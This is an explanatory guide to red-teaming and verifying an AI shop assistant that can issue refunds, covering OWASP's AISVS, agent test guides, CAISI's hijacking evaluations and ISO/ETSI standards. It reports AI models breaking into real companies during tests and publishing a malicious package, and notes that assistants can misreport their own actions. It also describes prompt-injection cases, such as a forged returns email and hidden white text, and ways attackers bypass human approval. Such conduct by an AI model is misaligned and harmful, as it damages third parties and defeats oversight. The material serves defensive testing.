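A test can also succeed without doing harm. The test for prompt disclosure (AITG-APP-07) would record a success if the assistant repeated its returns rule, even though the shop publishes that rule on its website. The AI Exchange's first step sets aside attacks whose success the owner would accept. The tester should still check the rest of the system prompt, which might contain something the shop wants to keep private.

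The hardest mismatch to notice is a missing test. For example, none of OWASP's 32 tests checks whether a shop's payment software enforces the shop's returns rule. The shop can use the blank template in OWASP's repository to write up its own direct test of the payment software, so that whoever changes that software later knows to run the test again.

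## Verifying an application against OWASP's AISVS

Attacking the shop assistant shows which attacks succeed, but not which protections are missing. OWASP's AISVS, modelled on the ASVS for websites, lists the protections an AI system should have, and an assessor checks them one at a time. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters.

OWASP released version 1.0 of the AISVS on 24 June 2026 at its conference in Vienna, according to *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026), an account of the event by the security company Xygeni. In late August, the project's front page, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, still listed 1.0 as the latest stable version, with 1.01 in development.

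### Chapters, numbers and the wiki

| Chapter | What an assessor would look at in the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Training data integrity and traceability | Nothing directly, because only the AI developer has the evidence |
| 2. Input validation | What happens to chat messages and emails before the model reads them |
| 3. Model lifecycle management and change control | Who approves a move to a new model version |
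| 4. Infrastructure, configuration and deployment security | The servers that run the assistant |
| 5. Access control and identity | Whose orders the assistant can open |
| 6. Supply chain security for models | Where the rented model comes from |
| 7. Model behaviour, output control and safety assurance | Code and links in replies |
| 8. Memory, embeddings and vector database security | The search index of help documents |
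| 9. Orchestration and agentic security | Limits and approvals for the refund tool |
| 10. Model Context Protocol (MCP) security | The connection between the assistant and its tools |
| 11. Adversarial robustness | How well the assistant withstands deliberate attacks |
| 12. Monitoring, logging and anomaly detection | Alerts about false refund requests |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. A vector database stores embeddings so that a search can find passages similar to a question. MCP is a common way of connecting LLM applications to tools. The application reaches each tool by sending requests to a program called an MCP server. Chapter 10 matters to the shop only if its assistant uses the refund tool or other tools through MCP.

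C9.4.3 is the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9. OWASP recommends writing it as v1.0-C9.4.3, because a number without a version refers to the latest text. Minor releases can add, remove or change requirements, so the meaning of a contract that names only C9.4.3 could change. The numbering also changed a lot before the release. While drafting the MCP chapter, for example, OWASP moved the requirement to check every tool call from 10.2.7 to 10.2.4. Articles written before June 2026 may therefore cite numbers that no longer match.

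An assessor working from the requirements alone has to invent the checks. The project's research wiki provides much of the missing guidance in entries for each of the 191 requirements. One column lists the attacks and real incidents that the requirement defends against. Another gives audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect, and the last records how mature the tools are and which research questions remain open. It makes sense to read the last column before marking a requirement as met, since a control that depends on immature tools deserves more testing.

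### What OWASP left out

OWASP says that the AISVS is not a governance framework, a risk management framework or a list of recommended tools. The shop therefore has to decide who may approve a launch, and for this OWASP points to documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. It also has to work out its own risks, perhaps with the Japanese institute's scoring method, and compare products itself if it needs a filter for malicious text.

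The standard also leaves out most ordinary web security. *序文*, the preface to a draft from a Japanese translation project, lists SQL injection and session management among the excluded subjects and tells organisations to apply the ASVS as well. An assistant could therefore meet all 191 requirements even if the shop's order page let a stranger download the customer database.

A European buyer may also ask about ETSI EN 304 223, a standard with 13 principles covering the life of an AI system (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026).

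### Choosing a level

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. OWASP intends Level 1 for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that are open to customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and other high-value targets. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2.

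The shop assistant talks to customers, handles their addresses and decides refunds, which meets all three conditions for Level 2, so the shop should check the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements. Fraud gives some reason to consider Level 3, but an attacker can take only what the payment software will pay out. Level 3 would be easier to justify if the shop let the assistant refund any amount without checking the order record.

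The shop can still adopt individual Level 3 requirements. *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a draft of chapter 9 from spring 2026, shows how the levels can divide one subject. At Level 1, the software running the agent must enforce limits on time, tokens and money for each run. At Level 2, it must also add up the spending across a chain of requests and stop the chain at a threshold. Level 3 adds a requirement to test runaway loops and partial failures.

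A partial failure can lead the assistant to refund a customer twice. If the payment software sends the refund but its confirmation never arrives, the assistant may try again. A tester can reproduce this on the staging copy by blocking the confirmation, so the shop should run that test whatever level it has chosen.

For a rented model, the AI developer holds most of the evidence for chapter 1. OWASP suggests citing specific requirements when evaluating suppliers, so the shop can send the developer the ones that apply. Until it gets evidence, it should record them as "not verified" rather than "not applicable", because poisoned training data could still affect the shop.

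### Evidence for five requirements

The five checks below come from different chapters. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog post about the April draft, describes requirement 2.1.1 as treating outside input as untrusted and screening it. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article from the consultancy LRQA, Beard says the controls in the released version include human approval for high-impact actions and a list of permitted MCP servers.

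For access control and memory, the shop can base its checks on similar controls published elsewhere. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* calls for software to authorise every tool call before it runs, using the identity of the user who started the request. *CCC Managed Vector Store Controls*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for every kind of search to apply access rules to individual documents. Neither document is part of AISVS, so an assessor must use the matching requirements from AISVS chapters 5 and 8 to claim conformance.

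| Check | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input validation:** a filter screens outside text before the model reads it | Logs show that the filter examined a marked test message sent by chat, by email and in an attachment | The filter examines chat messages but not emails | The shop has no filter, or has switched it off on the live site |
| **Access control:** software authorises each tool call as the customer who asked | Using customer A's login, the assessor asks the refund tool for customer B's money, and the tool refuses. The code applies the same rule to every tool | The order lookup checks who is asking, but the refund tool accepts any order | Every call uses one shared account with full rights |
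| **Memory and embeddings:** the search returns only what the user may see | A query from a customer account returns no staff documents in any kind of search | Ordinary searches enforce the rule, but searches filtered by date do not | The search returns everything, and the system prompt tells the model to keep staff documents private |
| **Orchestration:** a person approves high-impact refunds | Each large refund in the payment log has a named approver, and a test refund without approval fails | Staff approve refunds requested in the chat, but those requested by email go straight through | A written policy requires approval, but the software doesn't |
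| **MCP:** the live application connects only to permitted servers | The settings list each server by name, version and source, and the application refuses a test server that isn't listed | The list gives names without versions, so a tampered update could still connect | The application connects to any server |

"Partly met" counts as "not met" in the total because a requirement must hold in full. The "partly met" column is still worth filling in because developers can use it to see how much work remains. For example, adding email to an existing filter is a smaller job than installing a filter.

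The assessor has to decide what counts as outside text, which can include something as short as a title. *The first real standard for AI security* describes how, in February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, through the title of a GitHub issue. The title got the model to install a malicious package, which led to the credentials for publishing Cline's extension. At the shop, the assessor should put the marked text in email subject lines and attachment names as well as in the body.

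Customers' data can mix in conversation memory as well as in the search index. An earlier OWASP draft standard for LLM applications, *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, required at all three of its levels that this memory not confuse one user's prompts with another's. To check this, the assessor can open two conversations from different accounts, mention an invented order number in one and ask for it in the other. The assessor should also read the code that selects which conversation to resend, because a mix-up might occur only when the service is busy.

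Some firms use the AISVS as a questionnaire. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) recommends sending the questions to developers before they build anything, because some answers would lead to design changes that are expensive to make later. The consultancy says its clients needed fewer redesigns and less repair work, though it gives no figures and sells this kind of review. The advice makes sense for the shop, which could limit the order search to the logged-in customer far more cheaply before launch. But a developer's "yes" on a form is only a claim, so it would not justify marking any requirement as "met".

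### A control can exist and still fail

According to the draft preface, an assessor can verify AISVS requirements through testing, inspection or audit. Many checks therefore confirm that the organization has a control and has switched it on, while an attack test shows whether the control held against particular attempts.

Suppose the shop installs a filter that reads every email before the model does. The assessor inspects the settings, sends marked messages by each route and finds all of them in the filter's log, so the shop passes the input validation check. The tester then sends the 20 refund emails ten times each. The filter examines email 7, which imitates a note from the returns department, and lets it through every time. The model writes a refund request in four of the ten attempts.

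Both results are correct, because the requirement was to have a screening filter and the shop has one.

An application can also pass an attack test and fail a requirement. None of the attempts in the shop's leak test succeeded, but if the search logs show other customers' records reaching the model, the application fails the access requirement, and the shop should act on that failure.

The strength of the evidence from a requirement check therefore depends on the kind of control. The evidence is strong for fixed rules in software, such as the payment check, the search permissions and the list of MCP servers, until someone changes the code. It is weak for filters and system prompts. Human approval falls in between, because the software can force a member of staff to click "approve", but only a test with false refund requests shows whether that person reads the order.

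Attack tests of a filter can also cover points that a requirement check leaves out. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 planned scenarios for testing commercial filters, known as AI firewalls. In eight of them, testers send harmless text, including quoted malicious phrases and messages in several languages, to see whether the product wrongly blocks it. SecureIQLab also marks down products that stop an attack without logging it, because the security staff would never learn about the attempt. The shop's own filter test should check logging and also include harmless text, since a customer might quote a scam email while asking whether it is real.

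Beard recommends using AISVS requirements to strengthen penetration tests. At the shop, the assessor could go first and give the tester a list of every control whose effect depends on wording or on people. The tester would then spend his two weeks on those controls.

The final record for each control needs to state whether the requirement was met and how the control performed in the attack test. For the email filter, it could read: "The requirement was met on 3 September. Email 7 passed the filter in all ten attempts and led to four refund requests, all of which the payment software rejected." If the shop published only the first sentence, a buyer would reasonably assume that the filter stops such emails.

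## Testing agents and multi-agent systems

Email 7 got through the shop's filter all ten times, which mattered only because the assistant can issue refunds; a chatbot without tools would have written an odd reply. An agent can finish a chain of steps before any person sees the conversation, and each step can look normal even when the result is theft.

An agent also acts with somebody's access rights, so anyone who steers the agent can use those rights. If it saves notes between sessions, one successful attack can affect customers who arrive weeks later. If it works with other agents, it may treat their messages as instructions. Sending one message and checking the reply doesn't test for any of these problems.

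### The Cloud Security Alliance's twelve categories

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025) provides test steps written specifically for agents, sorted into 12 categories. The association released it on 28 May 2025 and lists no newer edition. The table applies each category to the shop and gives the closest entry in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, though the matches are approximate.

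| Category | A test at the shop | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Request a refund using a staff role that has expired | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Checker out of the loop | Leave an approval request unanswered | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Critical system interaction | Request a refund larger than the order | Tool misuse |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Give contradictory instructions about one return | Agent goal hijack |
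| Hallucination exploitation | Ask about an order that doesn't exist, and see whether invented details reach the refund tool | None |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Log in as the assistant and see which other systems open | Cascading failures |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Put a false returns deadline in a help page | Memory and context poisoning |
| Memory and context manipulation | Mention an invented order number in one session and ask for it in another | Memory and context poisoning |
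| Multi-agent exploitation | Send the assistant a message under another agent's name | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Cut off the model service halfway through a refund | None |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Install a harmlessly altered plugin and see whether any check notices | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Untraceability | Trace a payment back to the email that caused it | None |

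OWASP's two remaining entries, unexpected code execution and rogue agents, have no category of their own in the guide.

Huang's guide leaves out threat modelling, risk assessment, conventional application testing, tests of a model on its own, and repairs, so it can't replace a plan like the shop's. It also assumes readers already know how to run a penetration test. Huang says some of the methods are emerging practice and may need tools that are still being developed.

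### Test steps for permissions, memory and other agents

Part of the authorization category covers temporary permissions. The tester gives the agent a task that needs extra rights and tries to use those rights for something unrelated. When the task is over, the tester checks that the agent has lost them. The tester then runs several tasks in a row that need different rights, to see whether any rights carry over from one task to the next.

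At the shop, a manager with a high refund limit might ask the assistant to settle a complaint, then ask it in the same session to summarise the morning's emails. If the assistant still has her limit when it opens email 7, the sender could use instructions in that email to trigger refunds up to that amount. The tester can check this by looking at the identity and limit that the payment software recorded for each call.

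One of Huang's memory tests resets or shortens the agent's context and immediately attempts a restricted action. This applies even to the shop's assistant, which keeps nothing between conversations, because a model accepts a limited amount of text and the software must eventually drop some as a chat grows. If it drops the system prompt, the returns rule is lost too. A tester can hold a very long chat, ask for a refund near the end, and read the log to see what text reached the model.

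Huang's other memory tests include these:

- End a session that contained private information, then try to retrieve that information.
- Put a false note in the agent's saved memory and see how it affects later tasks.
- Split one sensitive operation across several sessions and see whether the system connects the parts.

The test with the false note will matter to the shop if it ever lets the assistant remember customers' preferences. The persistence phase in the GenAI Red Teaming Manual covers similar testing. A low success rate can also be more serious when the assistant has saved memory. An email that works once in 200 attempts costs the shop one refund, but if that success leaves a false returns rule in memory, the assistant may apply it in every later session.

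The multi-agent category needs a second agent, so suppose the shop adds a returns agent that reads the warehouse's records and tells the support assistant when a parcel has come back. Huang's steps for testing the pair include intercepting and altering their messages, issuing commands with one agent's credentials, having a fake agent impersonate a real one, and looking for loops in which the agents keep repeating each other's tasks.

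The tester could first send the support assistant a message under the returns agent's name from a different account. The software should reject the message before the model reads it. Next he could alter a warehouse note on the staging copy so that the real returns agent reports a parcel that never arrived. This message would pass any identity check. The payment software would still stop the refund by checking the order record, unless the returns agent also writes to that record. In that case, the payment check would rely on the same false information. The shop should find out who can write to the order record before it adds a second agent.

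Huang rarely states exactly what result counts as a pass. Many steps end with an instruction to observe or monitor the agent, and only some categories include example prompts. Huang does not say how many times to attempt each test and treats measures such as the share of successful exploits as outside the guide's scope. Testers have to get the number of attempts and the pass thresholds from other sources, such as the OWASP AI Exchange and IMDA.

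### What OWASP's and Microsoft's lists add

OWASP's agentic Top 10 lists risks and ways to reduce them, but it isn't a testing method. LatticeFlow AI, which assesses AI systems, counts 10 risks and 41 controls in it and links them to a separate layer of pass-or-fail evaluations. The list also introduces a design principle called least agency, which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A shop that followed this principle might let the assistant prepare refunds by email but issue them only in the chat.

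Microsoft's AI red team has its own taxonomy of the ways agents fail. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the first version, came out in April 2025. The team wrote it by going through current and expected designs and asking how each could fail and with what effect, so much of it was a forecast. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on deployed agents:

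- tampered plugins, tool descriptions and other components that an agent takes from outside
- goal hijacking, where instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent
- agents that gain rights by claiming a false identity or role
- attacks through what an agent sees on a screen it operates
- text early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- agents that reveal their own tools, prompts or approval rules

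Microsoft's team bypassed human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure. Some approvers had seen so many requests that they stopped reading them. In other cases, the agent decided when to ask for approval, and attackers could influence that decision. Attackers also divided harmful actions into steps too small to need approval. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in. Attackers often learned about an agent's tools by asking it, then used the answer to plan their next step.

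These findings are more useful than a forecast because they come from deployed products. But Microsoft describes how often each failure occurred only in words such as "very high frequency", without the number of exercises or success rates, and it doesn't say which of its earlier predictions were wrong. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that its red team helped shape the agentic Top 10, so Microsoft's list isn't independent of OWASP's.

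Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a team should ask whether the failure can happen in its system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Of the three documents, only the Cloud Security Alliance's guide gives testers steps to carry out.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has measured how much the result of an agent test depends on who writes the attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, uses AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and, while doing it, reads data that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds only if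 the agent completes the attacker's task.

CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks. They then tried the attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, so that an attack couldn't succeed just by fitting the tasks used to write it.

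The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not written them for. The model is two years old, so neither figure can be used to predict how a current model would do. The gap matters to the shop because a supplier who runs only public attacks could report a rate like 11% while an attacker who had studied the model succeeded far more often.

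CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts, using five tasks an attacker might set. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time on every try, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to almost 100%, so attacks must have succeeded often in some scenarios and rarely or never in others.

The five tasks ranged in harm from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that stealing data succeeded less often than average, but warned against ignoring it for that reason. Running a malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded. At the shop, a single average over leaked prompts and false payments would hide how often the false payments succeeded.

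Before relying on AgentDojo, CAISI's staff spent several days improving it. They fixed bugs in its scenarios, added new tasks and published the code. A supplier who reports an AgentDojo score should say which version it used.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, one success is unsurprising, so the more useful result is that the models differed sharply in how easily they were hijacked. More capable models were not always harder to hijack.

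Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but rarely the other way round. A tester with little time could therefore start with attacks that have worked on a resistant model. If the shop is choosing between two models, it should compare their resistance directly, since a higher score for general ability doesn't guarantee greater resistance.

### Testing the refund tool

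The first checks on the refund tool should be the ones that limit the loss if everything else fails.

| Order | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment software refuses a refund for an unreturned order, a second refund for the same return, or an amount above the price | Payment records and the balance of the dummy account |
| 2 | Each refund uses the rights of the person who asked, and extra rights end with the task | The identity that the payment software recorded |
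| 3 | A fixed rule in the software decides which refunds need approval | The code, and a test refund just above the limit |
| 4 | The approver sees the order, amount and recipient that the tool will actually use | The approval screen beside the tool call |
| 5 | If nobody answers, no payment happens | A request left open past its time limit |
| 6 | Every payment leads back to a conversation or email, a user and an approver | The logs, read by someone who didn't run the test |
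| 7 | The assistant's account can't change or delete those logs | A failed attempt to do so from that account |

The third and fourth checks address Microsoft's findings about approval. Microsoft advises building the approval message from the tool call, not from the agent's description of it. Otherwise a manipulated assistant could describe a $400 refund to a stranger as a correction to a delivery charge, and the approver would have no reason to object. The tester should also try four $90 refunds to one customer when refunds over $100 need approval. If all four go through without approval, the shop needs a limit on the total.

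For the fifth check, Huang suggests delaying the human response to see whether the system escalates the request to someone else. The shop should also check that the assistant can't get around an unanswered request by making a new one. The sixth and seventh checks follow the guide's category on untraceability, where Huang also has testers search the logs for personal data that shouldn't be there.

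Testers need evidence from outside the model because the assistant can misreport what it did. It might write "Your refund is on its way" after the payment software has rejected the request, or say that it can't help after the payment has gone out. A tester who relied on the assistant's replies, or on its summary of its own steps, could report a theft that never happened or miss a real one.

The strongest evidence is the state of the systems before and after each run. The tester records the dummy account's balance, the order record, the support ticket and the outgoing mail, runs the attack, then checks what changed. This also catches effects the tester wasn't looking for, such as an email to another customer. AgentDojo checks the state of its simulated environment in a similar way, according to Huang.

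### Isolating an agent under test

Testers have to let an agent act to test its actions, but the guides give little advice on keeping those actions inside the test. Huang lists "Set up protected testing environments" as a preparation step but doesn't explain how to do it. One other passage has testers check whether an agent tries to escape its sandbox, and another has them check whether a list of permitted addresses limits its network access. Both check the product's own defences, not the test environment.

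The guide also suggests using AI agents to look for security problems and says to give them the access they need to the target systems, but it doesn't say how to keep them away from everything else. For the hijacking tests that gave the agent command-line access, CAISI used a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. Each test asked the model to find secret information on another machine in a simulated network. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

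The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF* (2026) describes how three models behaved differently once they reached the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company and continued even though its reasoning showed signs that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. The third, an internal research model, compromised a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target had nothing to do with its task, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

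Testers can't rely on the model to notice where it is and stop. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that "a model’s own judgement is not a containment control". He recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and logging every attempt.

Blocking would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face's systems, the case that led Anthropic to check its own tests. Those models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages to the test environment. Every permitted service is a possible way out, so testers should keep the list of permitted services short and monitor traffic to them.

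Logging matters because such events are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organisation, about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure. An alert on any outgoing connection could have prompted a review on the first day.

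These tests told capable models to attack, without the usual safeguards against misuse. The shop's assistant has no such instructions, and its likelier accident is an email to a real customer or a refund from the real account. The same precautions work at a smaller scale:

- The staging copy can reach only the model service, a test mail server and the dummy payment account. Equipment outside the assistant's control blocks everything else and logs each attempt.
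- The mail server accepts the testers' outside emails but delivers only to their accounts.
- No password or key on the staging copy works on the live site.
- Invented companies and customers use web domains reserved for testing. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the real company had the same name as the fictional target.
- The contract names one person who checks the isolation, so that the shop and the testing firm can't each assume that the other has done it.

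Before the first attack, that person tries, from the staging copy, to open an outside website and email an outside address. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log. The check takes a few minutes, and the shop should repeat it after every change to the environment. If the testing firm uses an AI agent to write or send the attacks, that agent needs the same limits.

In the plan's last stage, testers repeat attacks on the live assistant, so this isolation isn't possible. During this stage, the shop should lower the refund limit to the value of the test orders and have a staff member watch the payments, with the authority to switch off the refund tool.

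## Formal test standards from ISO, IEC and ETSI

If a shop asks two firms to red team its assistant, one may count every false refund request as a successful attack while the other counts only refunds that are paid. The firms will probably also use different terms and report formats. Formal standards settle some of these choices, so a contract can cite a standard and both sides know what it requires.

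The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write joint standards for information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees and vote on the drafts. ETSI, which specialises in communications and information technology, is one of three European standards organisations that the European Union recognises, according to ETSI (2026).

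A formal standard can add agreed terms, required documents and, in some cases, certification. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, 2025) has about seven pages of definitions in its final draft. It also explains how to use existing templates for test documents, so two firms that follow it should produce reports with similar contents.

Certification means that an independent firm checks an organisation or product against a standard and issues a certificate. SGS, which sells testing and certification, offers certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 but only testing "aligned with" the ISO/IEC 42119 series, according to its *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). A certificate for 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing its AI. The shop could hold one even if its assistant still made refund requests in response to email 7, so a buyer who hears that a product is "ISO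 certified" should ask which standard the certificate names.

### How TS 42119-2 applies older testing standards to AI

ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE wrote the 29119 series for any organisation doing any kind of software testing. TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply that series and a separate standard on reviews to AI.

| Standard | What it covers | A use at the shop |
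|---|---|---|
| 29119-1 | Testing concepts | Agreeing what "test case" means before signing a contract |
| 29119-2 | Test processes for the organisation, for managing a test and for running it | Deciding who approves the plan and who can stop the test |
| 29119-3 | Test documents, with templates and examples | Writing the plan and the report |
| 29119-4 | Techniques for designing tests | Working out which emails to send |
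| ISO/IEC 20246 | Reviews of documents and other work | Reading the system prompt for mistakes before running anything |

The final ISO/IEC draft adds detail on using techniques from the older series for AI. It also has sections on testing data quality and models, which the older series didn't need, and an annex with an example risk assessment.

The approach is risk-based, which means that testers first identify what could go wrong and then choose the tests that suit those risks. The Japanese institute also starts from risks, but uses its scores mainly to decide which ones need action. In TS 42119-2 the risks determine the kind of test. Applied to the shop, the method could give this:

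| Risk | Part to test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email triggers a refund | Mail software, assistant and payment software together | Attack emails, with a check of the payment records |
| An old help page gives the wrong returns deadline | The help documents | A data quality check, which doesn't need the model |
| A new model version follows the returns rule less often | The model with the shop's system prompt | The same questions to the old and new versions |
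| The assistant is too slow during a sale | The whole service | A load test on the staging copy |

Without the second row, a tester might spend days asking the assistant about deadlines when someone could find the mistake by reading the page.

### Metamorphic testing on the shop assistant

Sometimes a tester can't say in advance what the right answer is. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) calls this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of judging whether a result is correct. A tester checking for false refunds can use the order record as the oracle. But if a customer writes that her shoes came apart after two months and asks whether the shop's policy on faulty goods covers them, no record settles the question, and two members of staff might disagree.

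Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques in 29119-4, gets round this by comparing answers with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone and checks whether it does. At the shop, he could proceed like this:

1. He writes the customer's email about the shoes.
2. He makes a second version with a paragraph in white text, which says that the returns department has already accepted the claim. The paragraph comes from the sender, so it should carry no weight.
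3. He makes a third version with white text of the same length about the weather, in case any extra text changes the answer.
4. He sends each version 50 times to the staging copy, in a new conversation each time, and counts how often the assistant says that the policy covers the shoes.

Suppose the assistant says yes 20 times to the first version, 41 times to the second and 21 times to the third. The false note raised the rate from 40% to 82%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 25 to 59 percentage points. The weather text made almost no difference. Even without knowing whether the shoes were faulty, the tester can report that a sender can influence the assistant's judgement.

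Detecting small effects takes many more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, a tester would have to send about 390 emails of each version. The method also can't catch an error that affects every version equally, so an assistant that told every customer yes would pass.

### Parts 7 and 8, still in development

TS 42119-2 covers every kind of AI system and isn't a guide to attacks. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, TS 42119-7, will cover those. Its planned scope includes definitions, choosing objectives and types of attack, planning and running an exercise, reporting the findings, and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. It will apply to all types of AI and follow the processes in 29119 where they fit.

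ISO and IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, Germany's standards body still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

Part 8, which Singapore proposed, is closer to the shop's product. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* will cover systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots and summarisers. It will explain how to test them with benchmarks and red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. Work began in September 2025. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but ISO/IEC still listed the project at the same early stage as part 7.

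The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and leaves out poisoned data, attacks that reconstruct a model's training data, and wider penetration testing. The shop would still need other methods to test its payment software and search index. The planned scope also doesn't mention tools, so it's unclear how much the standard will cover an assistant that issues refunds.

IMDA and EnterpriseSG, two government agencies, say in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that the standard builds on the Starter Kit and will make results easier to reproduce and compare. But according to the proposal, the standard won't set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Two firms could both follow it and find no leaks, one in 30 attempts and the other in 3,000. The second result is much stronger evidence, but readers would notice the difference only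 if both reports gave the number of attempts.

Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), is further along and had reached a final draft in 2026. It covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. A formal method proves mathematically that software obeys a rule. The shop could in principle prove that its payment software never pays without a return on record, but nobody can yet give such a proof for how a large language model reads email.

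### ETSI's requirements and test methods

The shop might see several ETSI documents cited in a supplier's offer. *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066) gives test methods. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets requirements, and TS 104 216 is supposed to explain how to check whether a system meets them.

ETSI's TR 104 066, from July 2024, covers testing machine learning components on their own. ETSI says that testers also need to test how a component works with the rest of a system, but that the report doesn't cover this. The shop's worst risks arise where the model connects to the mailbox and the refund tool, so they fall outside the report's scope.

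Much of the report covers ways to fool a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Some methods use the model's internal values to calculate the smallest change to an image that makes the model mislabel it. The shop can't use these methods because it rents its model. Other methods need only the model's answers, but they also alter inputs in small numerical steps, which is easier with pixels than with words. The report's measures of test coverage often depend on which of a network's units the test inputs activate, which the shop can't see either.

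In the report, non-determinism comes from systems that keep learning while they run. The shop's assistant is also non-deterministic, but it doesn't learn from its customers, so its answers vary for a different reason.

The general parts are the useful ones for the shop. Besides metamorphic testing, ETSI describes differential testing, in which the tester gives two systems the same input and investigates any difference between their outputs. The shop could do this with two candidate models. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that chairs ETSI's working group on AI testing, also points to TR 103 910, a report on test methods for machine learning that covers robustness, bias and security.

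ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, after publishing a first version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The new version carries more weight because national standards bodies voted on it. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia published ETSI's text in January 2026.

In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard gives duties to several groups. Developers create or adapt an AI system, and system operators put it into use. The shop built the assistant around a rented model and runs it, so it appears to be both. These provisions matter most for its testing:

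| Provision | Strength | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Shall | Make the assistant part of a security assessment before releasing it |
| 5.2.5-2 | Shall | Test before putting it into use, with support from developers |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
| 5.2.3-3 | Shall | Re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use |
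| 5.4.1-2 | Should | Treat a major update like a new model and test again |

None of them gives test steps, a number of attempts or a pass mark, so a firm could claim to have met 5.2.5-2 after an afternoon of typing questions into the chat.

Another provision, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Assessors could disagree about email 7 here for the same reason that OWASP's documents conflict: the model followed a stranger's instructions, but the shop lost nothing. ETSI also accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls in place, so it presumably doesn't expect every attack to fail. The text sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

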